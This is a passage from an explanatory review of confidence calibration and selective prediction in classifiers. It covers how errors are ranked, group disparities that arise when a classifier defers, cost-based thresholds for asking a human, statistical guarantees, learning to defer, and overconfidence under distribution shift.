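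The reason temperatures below 1 help is less clear. They make the confidence ranking depend more on the gap between the top two classes, which may be a better sign of a doubtful answer than the average of 1,000 logits. Some of the underconfident networks that need low temperatures may also have been trained with label smoothing, and lowering the temperature may undo part of the damage that smoothing does to the ranking. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

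Across all 523 networks, those with lower ECE tended to have higher AUROC, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.44) and varied by family. It was −0.74 among 33 ResNets but +0.76 among 28 networks from XCiT, a Vision Transformer family, so choosing the best-calibrated XCiT network would probably give one of the worse rankings in that family.

### Scores that rank errors better

The most reliable way to improve how answers are ranked by confidence is to add information that a single softmax output lacks. An ensemble does this when its members disagree. If all five members give an answer 95% confidence, the average is 95%. If four give it 99% and one gives it 10%, the average falls to 81%, though any of the four alone would have ranked it near the top. *What classifiers know what they don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared eight methods at the scale of ImageNet. The two best at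 measuring uncertainty were ensembles and MIMO, a single network that produces several answers at once.

Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*, use versions of one network saved during training instead of training several networks. They report better trade-offs between accuracy and coverage than earlier methods. Leaving dropout on and averaging thirty passes does not seem to be an adequate substitute for several networks. In tests by Galil and colleagues, it was consistently worse than one ordinary pass at ranking errors below correct predictions.

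Training can also improve the ranking. The best method in the study of 523 classifiers was knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the outputs of another. It improved both AUROC and ECE more than adversarial training or a larger pretraining set did, even when the imitated network was much worse on both measures. Galil and colleagues could not explain why. Zhu and colleagues had success with training methods that look for flat minima, meaning weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. Combining two such methods lowered confidence on wrong answers but not on right ones.

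Another idea is to examine the network's features, the list of numbers it computes from the input before the last layer computes the logits. If a photograph's features are far from those of typical cats, an answer of "cat" seems doubtful even when its confidence is high.

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested a simple version of this on a ResNet-18 that classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10's test photographs correctly. For each class, he averaged the 512 features of correctly classified examples, then scored each test photograph by its distance from the average of its predicted class. He also tried entropy, which measures how widely the softmax probabilities are spread over the ten classes, and combined the scores using logistic regression.

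| Score | AUROC | Errors in the most trusted 5,000 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 92.3% | 8 |
| Entropy | 92.3% | 8 |
| Feature distance | 82.2% | 48 |
| Confidence and entropy | 92.4% | 8 |
| All three | 88.1% | 34 |

Wrong answers lay further from their class average than right ones (0.71 against 0.56), but distance was much worse than plain confidence at ranking them. Adding distance to the other two scores made them worse, mostly among the most trusted answers. With 9,000 photographs kept, 281 errors remained with entropy and 286 with the three-part score.

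The three-part score was slightly better calibrated than the score that combined confidence and entropy, with an ECE of 1.9% against 2.6%, but it ranked predictions clearly worse.

Gogulapati trained only one network on one dataset, so the result may not generalize. His distance measure ignores correlations between features, and stronger measures exist. He also did not test distance for detecting inputs of a kind missing from the training data, another task for which it is popular. But *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that many methods designed for that task, like many calibration methods, made errors on familiar inputs harder to detect.

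To test whether a better ranking is available, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network on a ResNet-18's features to predict whether the ResNet-18's answer was wrong. If the second network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain information about errors that is missing from the confidence score.

On CIFAR-10, the second network's advantage hardly changed as the classifier trained. On CIFAR-100, its advantage over ordinary confidence grew large, with or without temperature scaling, but its advantage over ensembles did not. On the car photographs, ensembles were the only method to which the second network added little. Failing to find an advantage is weaker evidence than finding one, because a larger second network might find something that a small one missed.

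### Errors that share a cause

Cases with the same confidence level can differ in ways that the level does not reflect. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) describes an example from 2017 in which every dog in the training set had dark fur and every cat had light fur, so the classifier was highly confident that light-furred dogs were cats. If such dogs are rare, they hardly affect the calibration error, but the system misclassifies them without asking for human help.

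Bennette and colleagues looked for mistakes of this sort in image classifiers already corrected with temperature scaling. For each image, they found a small pixel change that altered the classifier's answer, and compared its size with the typical size at that confidence level. They then checked the images whose answers changed unusually easily, and found more errors than the classifiers' confidence implied. Some answers are therefore predictably less reliable than others with the same confidence, and researchers can find them without labelling every image first.

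### A good average with a bad group inside it

In the invented example, the system keeps 7,000 of 10,000 cases and gets 420 of them wrong. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 cases come from a small group, such as patients scanned with an unusual machine.

| | All cases | Errors | Kept cases | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | 9,400 | 900 (9.6%) | 6,600 | 340 (5.2%) |
| Small group | 600 | 100 (16.7%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
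| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 7,000 | 420 (6%) |

The threshold lowers the overall error rate from 10% to 6% but raises it from 16.7% to 20% in the small group. Adjusting confidence to match overall accuracy does not solve this. A mean confidence of 94% on kept cases in both groups would match the overall accuracy but be 14 points too high for the small group.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in real data. They chose five datasets in which classifiers are known to rely on a misleading clue.

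| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in chest X-rays | A chest tube or other device |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words |

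The chest X-rays show how this can harm patients. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose condition may be undiagnosed.

Jones and colleagues made a group of each combination of true label and clue, such as "fluid, no device". They trained standard networks that had no information about the groups, then raised the threshold and measured the accuracy of each group. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The group with the lowest accuracy to begin with fared differently:

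- On CelebA, its accuracy fell as the system deferred more, so within this group the more confident answers were more often wrong.
- On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, its accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as overall coverage fell from 100% to 50%. Over the same range, the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

Even on MultiNLI, the disparity grew as coverage fell. The worst group's error rate was 1.5 times the next-worst group's at full coverage and five times the next-worst group's at half coverage.

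To judge how much of this was due to the threshold, Jones and colleagues calculated what would happen if it treated all groups alike. In the invented example, the threshold keeps 73% of all right answers and 42% of all wrong ones. If it kept the same shares within the small group, that group would have 366 right answers and 42 wrong ones, an error rate of 10% instead of the actual 20%. In the experiments, the real thresholds also did substantially worse for the worst group than thresholds that treated all groups alike would have done.

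Their explanation uses an answer's margin, which is its confidence on a scale where 50% counts as zero, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. A threshold removes answers with margins near zero and keeps both the confident right answers and the confident wrong ones.

Suppose the margins in a group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the mean is 1, the group's accuracy is 84%, and deferring the answers with margins between −1 and 1 raises accuracy on the rest to 96%. If the mean is −0.25, accuracy starts at 40% and the same threshold lowers it to 32%, because more of the curve lies below −1 than above 1. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of symmetric curves, deferring more raises accuracy if at least half of the group's answers are right and lowers it otherwise.

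Raising the confidence threshold can also lower a group's accuracy when most of its answers are right, if the distribution of its margins is lopsided. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst groups started above 50% accuracy but had a long tail of confident mistakes, and their accuracy first rose and then fell as the threshold increased. The small group in the invented example would need a similar tail for this to happen. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot help, because it rescales all the margins without changing their order.

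Jones and colleagues had more success when they changed the training to group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss instead of the average loss over all cases. This made the groups' accuracies much more similar when the classifier answered every case. Deferring more cases then consistently improved accuracy on the worst group, at about the same rate as in the even-handed comparison, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Group DRO requires a group label for every training case, so it can't be used to improve accuracy for a group that nobody has identified.

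### Multicalibration and separate thresholds

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues introduced in 2018, requires confidence to match accuracy within many groups as well as overall. The groups may overlap, so the same patient can count among women, among the over-70s and among those scanned at night. In its strict form, the condition for every group in the collection and every confidence *p* is:

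P(answer is right | confidence = *p* and the case is in the group) = *p*

Some calibration error is unavoidable in practice, so whether a classifier passes depends on how the error is measured. The definition that Rabanser and Papernot use multiplies a group's calibration gap by its share of all cases. Among the kept cases of the invented example, the small group is 14 points overconfident but makes up only 5.7% of the total, so it contributes 0.8 points, which is within a tolerance of 1 point. Someone who cares about small groups should also check the unweighted gaps.

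Multicalibration can improve the ranking of cases by confidence, which applying a single temperature to every case in a two-class problem cannot do. Rabanser and Papernot draw on a 2025 result by Gollakota and colleagues that links multicalibration to the test with a second network. If such a network can predict the classifier's errors better than the confidence does, the confidence is wrong on some group of cases, possibly one defined by features inside the network. Correcting the confidence for that group changes how its cases rank against those in other groups.

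In the invented example, correcting the small group's confidence would lower its average from 94% to 80%. Suppose all 400 of the group's kept cases then fall below the threshold. The system would keep 6,600 cases, with 340 errors, and send people 3,400 cases instead of 3,000. One in five of the extra cases contains an error, about the same rate as in the cases people already review, so reviewing them is about as useful.

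A stricter threshold for the small group would have the same effect as lowering the classifier's confidence there, and it is easier to explain and change. This remedy makes sense when three conditions hold.

The system must be able to tell which group a case belongs to. It can do this easily when the group is defined by scanner type, but it cannot when the group is "fluid, no device", because it is still trying to determine whether there is fluid. It could instead apply a stricter threshold whenever it answers "no fluid" for a patient without a device, since the missed patients from that group would be among those cases.

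The group must also have enough labelled cases. With 80 errors in 400 kept cases, the true error rate is probably between 16% and 24%. With 4 errors in 20, it could be from 6% to 44%. Splitting the data into more groups protects more kinds of case but leaves fewer labelled cases in each.

A confidence threshold helps within a group only if the network tends to be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. For the worst-performing group in CelebA, a stricter threshold would have raised the error rate on the cases the network still answered. The operator of such a system would have to send the whole group to humans, find a better confidence score or retrain the network.

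Even when all three hold, members of the small group wait for a person more often. They get better service than everyone else if the wait is short and the person is good, but if the queue is long, they get fewer mistakes and more delay. Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve. Error rates by group would not show this, so an operator who checks them also needs to check each group's coverage and waiting times.

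## Choosing the threshold and testing what it guarantees

### The rule from costs

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters spoiled by worn type or electrical noise. The machines could either guess a character or reject it. Chow assigned a loss to each outcome and worked out the rule with the lowest expected loss.

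When a person answers the rejected cases, the rule depends on three quantities:

- *L*, the cost of a mistake;
- *c*, the cost of asking the person;
- *h*, the person's error rate on the cases that the system defers.

Let *p* be the probability that the classifier's answer is right.

average cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × *L*

average cost of asking = *c* + *h* × *L*

Acting costs no more than asking when

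*p* ≥ 1 − *h* − *c* ÷ *L*

Suppose a mistake carries a loss of 100, asking a person carries a loss of 2, and the person is wrong 3% of the time. The expected loss from asking is then 2 + 0.03 × 100 = 5. Acting without help has the same expected loss when the classifier has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence threshold is 0.95.

If calling for help were free, the threshold would be 0.97, the person's accuracy. If a mistake cost only 4, the threshold would be 0.47, and a two-class classifier would never call for help, because its confidence is never below 0.5.

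Researchers often combine the two parts of the asking cost into one number. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version of Chow's rule in which a mistake costs 1, a rejection costs *c*, and the system rejects a case when no class has a probability above 1 − *c*. In the example above, *c* is 5 ÷ 100, or 0.05.

The threshold of 0.95 applies to each case separately. It is a mistake to look for a threshold at which the kept cases are right 95% of the time on average. The accuracy figures that Allahyar and colleagues report for the GLiDE model show the difference. With the same costs as above, the bill for 100 cases would be:

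| Threshold | Cases kept | Errors among them | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 18.5 | 1,850 |
| 0.7 | 76.1 | 6.1 | 728 |
| 0.8 | 67.9 | 3.4 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 56.0 | 1.5 | 366 |
| ask every time | 0 | 0 | 500 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the model is right on 95% of the cases it handles itself, yet the system costs as much as asking a human every time. The table implies that answers with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 are right only 84% of the time. Acting on one of them costs 16 on average, compared with 5 for asking.

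Chow's rule minimizes expected loss only if the probabilities are exact. Chow showed in 1970 that exact probabilities also let us calculate the error rate at any threshold from the rejection rates alone, without labeling any cases, but neither result holds if the classifier is overconfident.

### What overconfidence adds to the bill

The invented system with 10,000 cases uses a threshold of 0.95, which suits the costs above. It keeps 7,000 cases and defers 3,000.

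| | Errors among kept cases | Cost of those errors | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As implied by confidence | 140 | 14,000 | 15,000 | 29,000 |
| Actual | 420 | 42,000 | 15,000 | 57,000 |

Overconfidence almost doubles the total cost. Asking a person about all 10,000 cases would have cost 50,000, so this system costs more than no automation. The cases it keeps have an error rate of 6%, but acting without asking is worthwhile only below 5%.

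A higher threshold could make the system worth using if confidence separates correct answers from errors well enough. Suppose the 4,000 most confident answers contain 120 of the 420 errors. Keeping only those answers and asking a human about the rest would cost 42,000, with 12,000 for mistakes and 30,000 for asking.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) found the same effect on real data. Its classifiers predict whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm migrating salmon, and an expert can review each day's prediction at a cost of 1. Chow's rule cost 0.416 per day with the main classifier. With a deliberately overconfident classifier, it cost 1.478 per day, more than reviewing every day would have cost.

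### When some mistakes cost more than others

In the river study, Yu and colleagues set illustrative costs of 100 for a missed warm day and 3 for a false alarm. If the expert is always right, a review is worthwhile when the expected cost of a mistake is above 1, the cost of the review. An answer of "safe" therefore needs a review if its chance of being wrong is above 1/100, and an answer of "too warm" if that chance is above 1/3. These limits correspond to confidence thresholds of 0.99 and 0.67.

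A single threshold of 0.95 would be too low for "safe" answers and too high for "too warm" answers. The system would act on a "safe" answer with 96% confidence, at an expected cost of 4, and request a review of a "too warm" answer with 80% confidence, even though acting on it has an expected cost of only 0.6.

Unequal costs can also change which answer is best. If nobody is available to ask, the rule that Allahyar and colleagues give for yes-or-no questions is to answer "yes" when its probability is at least

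cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

For the river, this is 3 ÷ 103, so the system should warn of a warm day even when the probability is only 3%.

With two classes, the thresholds divide the probability scale into three zones. In the river example, the system answers "safe" when the probability of a warm day is below 1%, answers "too warm" when it is above 67%, and asks for human help when it is in between.

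In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) look for the best position of the middle zone when people can review only a limited number of cases. If the goal is accuracy, people should review the cases with predicted probabilities closest to 50%. Another possible goal is F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms and equals 1 when there are none. The best zone for F1 can lie off-centre because F1 ignores correctly rejected negatives, and how far off depends on how common positives are.

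In simulations with most scores near 0 or 1, the best F1 was about 0.93 when people reviewed 20% of cases, and further reviews added less and less. Muric and Minton also applied the method to their company's software for deciding whether two records describe the same person or thing. They calculated an F1 above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of pairs.

However, they had no correct labels for those pairs. The calculation assumes that the software's probabilities are exact and the reviewers make no mistakes, so 0.985 is a forecast that still needs to be tested.

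### A threshold with a guarantee

Costs are often hard to state, and Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of setting them for an autopilot that can disengage. The usual alternative is to limit selective risk and let the classifier decide as many cases as that limit allows, an approach that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek. Another option is to limit the share of deferred cases, which *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends when the bottleneck is how fast people can review them.

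Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure finds a confidence threshold for a given limit on selective risk, the error rate on the inputs the classifier answers itself. The user chooses the limit and a small number δ, the acceptable chance that the true selective risk exceeds it.

1. Sort a set of *m* labelled cases, none of them used in training, by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the middle case, and count the cases above it and the errors among them.
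3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate above that threshold.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to keep more cases. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat, halving the range each time. With 5,000 cases this takes 13 rounds.
6. Return the last threshold and its bound.

For *n* kept cases with *e* errors, the bound in step 3 is the error rate *b* that solves

P(at most *e* errors in *n* cases, if the true error rate is *b*) = δ ÷ number of rounds

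An error rate above *b* would make a result this good very unlikely.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure with δ = 0.001, using half of each test set to choose the threshold and the other half to check it.

| Photographs | Network | Target error rate | Error rate in the check | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 5% | 4.1% | 44.5% |
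| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 2% | 1.9% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 5% | 4.7% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.6% | 25.9% |

In all 38 such tests, the error rate in the check never exceeded the bound. These results are some of the best evidence that thresholds can work, but on the harder collections the networks had to defer most photographs to get the error rate below 5%.

The procedure uses confidence only to rank the cases, and it counts errors directly, so an overconfident network can have the same guarantee as a calibrated one. If the ranking is poor, coverage falls or the procedure ends with a bound far from the target, so the operator has to check the bound rather than assume it meets the target.

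### How many cases a claim needs

Testers often want to claim "with 95% confidence" that a system's error rate is below some limit. The 95% describes the test, not the classifier's confidence in its predictions. It means that a system with an error rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

If a system's error rate is 0.1%, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* cases is 0.999 to the power *n*. This falls to 5% at 2,995 cases. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 kept cases without a single error to claim, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 0.1%. Any error in the test raises the number of cases needed.

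| Claim, with 95% confidence | Kept cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

Only cases above the threshold count. With a coverage of 70%, the tester needs almost 4,300 labelled cases to get 3,000 kept ones.

A system can easily fail such a test even if its true error rate is below the limit. With an error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 3,000 cases. An operator who wants to show that the error rate is below 0.1% therefore needs either a much better system than this or a much larger test.

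### Why trying many thresholds weakens the claim

Suppose the true error rate is 1% at every threshold tested. A test on 299 kept cases then has a 5% chance of finding no errors and supporting the false claim that the rate is below 1%. If a tester tries 20 thresholds, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the tests all use the same set of cases, they overlap and the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%, because each extra threshold is another chance to pass by luck.

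Geifman and El-Yaniv account for testing several thresholds by dividing δ, the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, by the number of rounds in the search. With 13 rounds, claiming an error rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence requires about 5,560 kept cases without an error, compared with 2,995 for a single threshold.

Their proof has a gap because it assumes that all the thresholds were fixed in advance, but the search picks each one after the first using results from the same labels. The search could have reached any of thousands of thresholds in those 13 rounds, so dividing by 13 may be too lenient. The 38 tests suggest that the practical effect is small.

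An operator can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on one set of labelled cases and testing it once on another. The operator can also list thresholds in advance, test them from strictest to most lenient with the full δ for each, and stop at the first failure. A false claim is then possible only if the first bad threshold on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

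### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a guarantee about an average. Each labelled case has a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the threshold. In a system that defers, the loss could be 1 if the system acts and is wrong, and 0 if it is right or asks a person. With *n* calibration cases and a target α, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

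(total loss on the calibration cases + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the new case as an unsupervised error, which is the worst outcome. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 2%, the method picks the lowest threshold that leaves at most 19 unsupervised errors.

This limits errors as a share of all cases, which is different from selective risk. If the system keeps only one case in ten, errors on 2% of all cases mean a 20% error rate on the cases it keeps.

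The method does not apply directly to selective risk, because it requires a loss that never rises when the threshold rises. Suppose a system keeps 200 cases with 10 errors, an error rate of 5%. If a higher threshold removes 50 correct answers and no errors, the rate rises to 6.7%. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without this condition, the average loss can exceed the target by almost any amount up to the maximum possible loss.

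*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to selective risk. A kept case has a loss of 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and a deferred case has a loss of α. The average loss is at most α exactly when selective risk is at most α.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how stable the threshold is. Let *K* be the largest number of places in the confidence order that the threshold moves when someone removes one case. For targets below 50%, the average loss can exceed α by at most

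2 × (1 − α) × average *K* ÷ (*n* + 1)

With a target of 5%, 1,000 calibration cases and an average *K* of 3, this term adds 0.57 percentage points to the target. To get a limit on selective risk, an operator has to divide the term by the coverage, a step missing from the printed result. At 70% coverage, it becomes 0.81 points, so the guaranteed error rate would be 5.8%. Angelopoulos expects *K* to be small in practice because most classifiers rank their answers reasonably well.

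### What the guarantees cover

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee in conformal risk control is an average over both the calibration cases and the new case. The threshold from a particular calibration set can therefore miss the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on a network that outlines polyps in pictures of the gut, aiming to miss at most 10% of each polyp's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits had a miss rate above 10%.

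An operator normally has just one calibration set, and the procedure of Geifman and El-Yaniv limits the chance that it is misleading. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) offers the same kind of protection for classifiers that give a list of possible labels instead of a single answer. With 1,000 labelled cases, its method allows at most 38 lists to omit the true label if the operator is to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of future lists will omit it. Conformal risk control would allow 49 for a 5% target. The stricter count is the better choice for a safety claim about one particular system.

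All these guarantees depend on new cases resembling the tested ones. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states this condition as exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantees do not ensure that any individual answer is correct. An error rate below 1% still allows almost 70 errors among 7,000 kept cases. All of those errors could be among the 400 kept patients from the unusual machine in the earlier example, giving that group an error rate of about 17%.

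### Learning to defer

A single confidence threshold does not account for people being better at some cases than at others. Suppose the classifier is 90% sure on each of two scans, and the doctor is wrong on 1% of scans like the first and 20% of scans like the second. With the earlier costs, the best threshold is 0.97 for the first scan and 0.78 for the second. The system should therefore ask the doctor about the first and act on the second, but a single threshold would treat both the same way because the classifier is equally confident in each.

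Learning to defer trains a system to make this distinction. As Yu and colleagues recount, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2018 using records of experts' decisions to train a classifier together with a second component that decides when to defer. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag proposed giving the network an extra output for "defer". Training raises this output on cases the expert answered correctly, and the system defers when it is higher than the output for every class. With enough data and a flexible enough network, this leads to the best division of work between the network and the expert.

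The method needs a record of the expert's answers as well as the correct ones. The record has to represent the people who will do the work, so a new reviewer with different strengths would need new data. The best combination can also be hard to compute. Muric and Minton cite a 2023 proof that this is true in general, even for linear classifiers.

Yu and colleagues compared several policies on 1,208 days of river data, with a simulated expert who is always right.

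| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 31.0% | 0.416 |
| Learned estimate of the classifier's errors | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| No reviews, answers chosen by cost | 0% | 0.596 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1.000 |

The learned estimate of error risk combines confidence with other signals, such as disagreement between models and distance from the training data. It ranked errors better than confidence alone, with an AUROC of 88.9% against 86.9%, but took more computation. The threshold for a "safe" answer is a 1% chance of error, but the estimate was learned from only 1,195 days, about 98 of which had errors. That is very little data for telling a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%.

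The learned estimate cut the daily cost from 1.478 to 0.566 with the deliberately overconfident classifier. It beat Chow's rule on six of 12 other classifiers. A simpler correction that used only the confidence and the predicted class did the same, and the study was inconclusive about which of the two had the lower average cost. Most of the benefit seems to come from correcting the confidence, so recalibration is the sensible first step.

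Two versions of learning to defer cost 1.048 and 1.310 per day, more than reviewing every day. This was a poor test of the idea because Yu and colleagues kept the classifier fixed instead of training it together with the deferral component. They also trained on simulated experts who were right 90% of the time on every kind of day, so the experts had no special strengths for the system to learn.

The study also confirms that *h* belongs in the cost formula. On days when the learned policy deferred, the classifier alone was right 93% of the time. Reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered the whole system's accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and reviewers with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. With reviewers who were right only 70% of the time, including their error rate in the rule cut the daily cost from 1.994 to 1.563, partly because the system deferred less often.

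### A threshold that asked too often

In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) built a system that sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six types of defect. The system sends a photograph to a person if the network's confidence is below 0.90 or if the top two classes are less than 10 points apart. They chose these limits to be cautious and fixed them before the final test, without optimizing them. In the test, the network classified 268 of 270 photographs correctly.

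| Confidence | Photographs | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.60 | 14 | 50.6% | 85.7% | ask a person |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 79.9% | 100% | ask a person |
| 0.90 and above | 33 | 93.1% | 100% | act |

The system sent 237 photographs for human review, which caught two errors, both in predictions with confidence below 0.60. The 223 reviews in the middle row caught no errors, and the limit on the top two classes caught no additional ones. If the reviewers make no mistakes, this arrangement costs less than having no reviews only when a classifier error costs more than about 118 times as much as a review.

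The network was underconfident, with a mean confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 99%. A threshold of 0.60 would have sent 14 photographs for review, including both that the network got wrong, but we can pick that value only because we already know about those two errors. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya could not have found it by counting errors on their validation set, because the network made none there and so no threshold would have missed any. They recommend calibrating the network and choosing a new threshold on representative factory data before anyone uses the system.

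The strict threshold also left only 33 automatic decisions, which is little evidence that they are safe. All 33 were right, but the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 89.4% to 100%, so the error rate could be above 10%. The same method applied to the full test set, where the network made two errors, gives an upper limit below 3% for its overall error rate. At a coverage of 12%, showing that the automatic decisions are wrong less than 0.1% of the time would require about 24,500 labelled photographs, with no errors among the 3,000 that the system keeps.

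## Confidence on inputs unlike the training data

A threshold's test results apply only while new cases resemble the tested ones. Camera lenses get dirty, hospitals buy new scanners, and customers ask about products that did not exist when engineers trained the classifier. These are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a classifier receives after deployment and those used to train and test it.

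Some shifts degrade the input, such as when cloud covers part of a satellite picture of a harbour. The classifier will make more mistakes on such pictures, so its confidence should fall as much as its accuracy does.

Other inputs show a familiar class in a new form. A dog of a breed missing from the training set is still a dog, and most people would recognize it as one. The classifier's confidence can stay high if it is usually right about such dogs, but should drop otherwise.

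An input can also belong to a class that the classifier has never seen. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an aeroplane shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Every possible answer is wrong, so accuracy is zero. Confidence cannot fall to zero, because the highest softmax probability is at least 50% with two classes and 10% with ten. The best possible result is a confidence near this minimum, which would be below any sensible threshold.

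### Why confidence can rise with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that many networks become more confident when an input is far enough from the training data. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For almost any input, if all its numbers are multiplied by the same factor, the network's confidence approaches 100% as the factor grows.

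For a given set of active units, the network only multiplies and adds, so each logit is a linear function of the input. The points where units switch on or off divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear function.

Multiplying an input by a growing factor moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never re-enter it. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually stay in one. From there on, every logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others keeps widening, so the softmax confidence approaches 100%.

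Suppose that in this last region the gap between two classes is half the factor, minus 1. At a factor of 4, the gap is 1 and the confidence is 73%. The confidence rises to 98% at a factor of 10 and 99.99% at 20. Temperature scaling only delays the rise. With a temperature of 2, the network reaches 99.99% at a factor of 38.

The theorem has three conditions:

- No two classes may have identical weights in the same region, because the gap between their logits would then never grow. Hein and colleagues think this hardly ever happens in a normally trained network.
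- The word "almost" excludes directions in which two classes tie exactly for the highest rate.
- Inputs must be able to grow without limit, which pixel values cannot.

The theorem also doesn't cover Vision Transformers, whose layers are not piecewise linear.

Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the valid range. But when the researchers forced the values back into that range, the network's confidence stayed above 95% for nearly all the images, so limiting pixel values gives little protection by itself.

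Some classifiers become less confident on inputs far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each training example's influence on the logits fades with its distance from the input. Far from all the examples, the logits approach zero and the predicted probabilities of the classes become nearly equal.

ReLU networks can also be trained to have low confidence on noise. Hein and colleagues added noise images to training and penalized confidence on them. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible, and its error rate on ordinary photographs did not rise. Its mean confidence on photographs of house numbers also fell, from 80% to 26%. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like its training data, its mean confidence stayed at 76%.

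The theorem shows that a ReLU network is not guaranteed to have low confidence on inputs far from its training data. It does not establish how confident the network will be on smaller departures, such as a slightly blurred image or a new breed of dog.

### Distorted photographs

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published the first large comparison of confidence methods under distribution shift. They distorted test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each, which produced 80 versions of each test set. The table gives the ECE over these versions.

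| Test photographs | Single network | With temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted photographs, helped less as the distortion grew. On CIFAR-10 it cut the median ECE by 61% but the upper quartile by only 38%. Ensembles did better, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy distortion, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

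The results were less encouraging on other data. For a model that predicts ad clicks, temperature scaling raised the median ECE under shift from 9.7% to 11.3%, and an ensemble had 10.0%. Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 new classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

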